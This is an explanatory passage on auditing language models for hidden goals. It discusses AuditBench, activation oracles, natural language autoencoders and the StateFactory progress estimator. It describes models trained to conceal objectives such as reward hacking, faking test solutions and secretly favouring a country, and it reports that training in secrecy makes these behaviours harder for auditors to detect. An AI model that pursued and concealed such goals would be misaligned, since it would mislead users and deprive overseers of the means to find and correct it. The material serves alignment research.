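Auditors need to find goals that a model keeps across many conversations and doesn't reveal, unlike a planned rhyme, which is harmless and lasts a few seconds. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a goal by training a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers are judged. Four teams of investigators then examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

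The investigators had to produce a correct description in words, and they didn't need a list of the model's state variables to do it. But they audited only one model, and human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right.

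It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the suspect model's internals did worse than the best tool, and some lowered the success rate below that of chat alone. One that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%, largely because the model began falsely reporting faults.

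Internal tools did help in some cases. With one version of a model biased against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using a model trained to describe activations. Two of the tools that only vary the prompts did slightly better, with 15 each. For another behaviour, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent failed to guess that the suspect model was faking solutions to programming tests. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model now available, and a better one might have inferred more from the same evidence.

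Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training in secrecy. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group and slightly lowered it in the hardest.

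This may be because a model that learned a behaviour from documents has a description of it that tools can retrieve, while a model that learned from examples may have only the tendency. A goal that emerges from ordinary training with rewards would probably be more like a behaviour learned from examples, so success with models trained on documents could make auditors overconfident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that it is unclear whether results with planted behaviours apply to natural ones.

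Not all 14 behaviours are goals. Secretly favouring Russia's interests could be one, but becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation is just a habit. The overall success rates don't separate goals from habits.

Some audits produce perfect scores under easier conditions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The feature associated with the objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared text in which the model was pursuing the objective with text in which it wasn't, and an auditor who could already separate the two would know much about the objective.

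### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle found the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 runs. This is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, a method Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed in *Activation Oracles*. They gave the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations was positive, and inserted the activations at those placeholders in the oracle's early layers. They trained it on about a million examples, including questions about the other model's instructions and about the text before or after the recorded tokens.

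They then tried the oracle on models given extra training to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, and the word wasn't in the text. It named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method of looking inside the model managed just 4%. On models with a secret instruction, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two models together. The first turns an activation h into a short description in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers measure success by

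FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, h̄ is the average activation, and E averages over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always returning the average. Their trained models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers repeated the rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they edited the words related to the rabbit rhyme, for example changing "rabbit" to "mouse". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the ending as intended about half the time. They also gave the tool to agents investigating the model with the hidden reward-hacking objective. These agents found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the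 training data that had produced it.

However, the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and check important findings in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Suppose the first model always wrote "key" for activations about the exit and "exit" for activations about the key. If the second model learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be perfect and every description would be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on accurate summaries of text and penalise departures from that style, which makes such a swap unlikely, though the reconstruction score wouldn't detect one if it occurred.

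In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests of the method improved early in training, but that scores on some auditing tests could fall if training continued. We would expect this if reconstruction and useful description are partly different skills.

The describing model may also infer information that it doesn't read from the activation, just as the non-linear probe could assemble a map itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that such a model can reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it without revealing anything else about the activation. Secret words are a useful check because the text never contains them. An equivalent check for a hidden goal would be to have the describing model identify it from conversations in which the behaviour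 of the model being studied gave no sign of it.

### Goals in words and goals over variables

A goal defined over state variables, such as "at the exit with the key", is either met or not met in each state of the grid, so a planner can use it directly. A goal stated in words is much less precise. Suppose an oracle reports that a model's goal is for the user to guess "tree". Two observers could accept this report and still disagree about whether the goal is met if the user only thinks of the word, or whether the model would stop giving hints if the user asked to end the game.

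Even a successful edit may not show what a sentence refers to. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of earning a reward, and Opus 4.6 changed its answers. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edited activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers. The edit would have the same effect in all three cases, but only a belief about rewards would reveal what the model was aiming for.

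Because an oracle describes goals in words, nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that detection methods can find only the goals on the observer's list. A probe for cheese can't detect that an agent is seeking a red gem, but an oracle with both words in its vocabulary could report either goal. It might still describe an unfamiliar goal with the nearest word it has.

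The describing model also supplies much of the factoring. English has separate words for users, keys and exits, so a description will mention them separately even if the agent's activations don't represent them that way. Reading a goal this way requires activations that another model can decode, in whatever format. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" without disturbing the rest of the poem requires more, because an engineer has to be able to isolate the difference between the activations for the two words.

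### Factoring supplied from outside

A language model can write out the variables of a situation as text, even if its activations don't separate them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, used such text to estimate how close an agent was to a given goal. Their system, StateFactory, has a language model turn each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It describes the goal in the same form and measures how similar the two descriptions are.

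Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet. The system looks for the object that best matches this description and scores each attribute separately. If the mug is hot but still on the table, temperature scores 1 and location scores, say, 0.4, so the estimate is their average, 0.7. Moving the mug to the cabinet raises only the location score. The mug's colour and everything else in the room have no effect on the estimate.

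The researchers tested this on 2,454 sequences of actions from five text environments, including household tasks, online shopping and stacking blocks. They compared the estimates with the true progress at each step. Their error measure D depends on the correlation ρ between the two:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. The error fell as they divided the description more finely (the correlations here follow from the average errors, so they are approximate):

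| Format of the description | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text summary of the state | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Separate objects | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Much of the improvement came from summarising the text, before any division into objects, but separating the objects and then their attributes clearly helped too. Using these estimates to rank possible actions raised an agent's success rate on household tasks from 34% to 56%.

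Factoring had a smaller advantage over simply asking a language model to rate the agent's progress. That method had an average error of 0.322, compared with 0.297 for StateFactory. The language model's ratings were more accurate in two of the five environments, stacking blocks and a text adventure with locks and keys. Both have clearly separate variables, so explicit factoring might seem most useful there. The model could presumably track the variables without writing them down in a fixed format.

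Both methods used GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose activations produced only blurred maps of the grid. In StateFactory, the model's written list of objects and attributes is part of the observer's description. The list is easy to read and edit, but that doesn't show that an agent built on the same model uses such a list to choose its actions.

StateFactory also takes the goal as an input, but the goal is what an auditor would be trying to find. The auditor could enter several candidate goals and see which one the agent made steady progress towards. But StateFactory uses the goal it is given to decide which details of each observation to keep. If the auditor entered "reach the exit" for an open grid, StateFactory might leave out a key that isn't needed to reach the exit, and the auditor wouldn't see that the agent kept going back for it.
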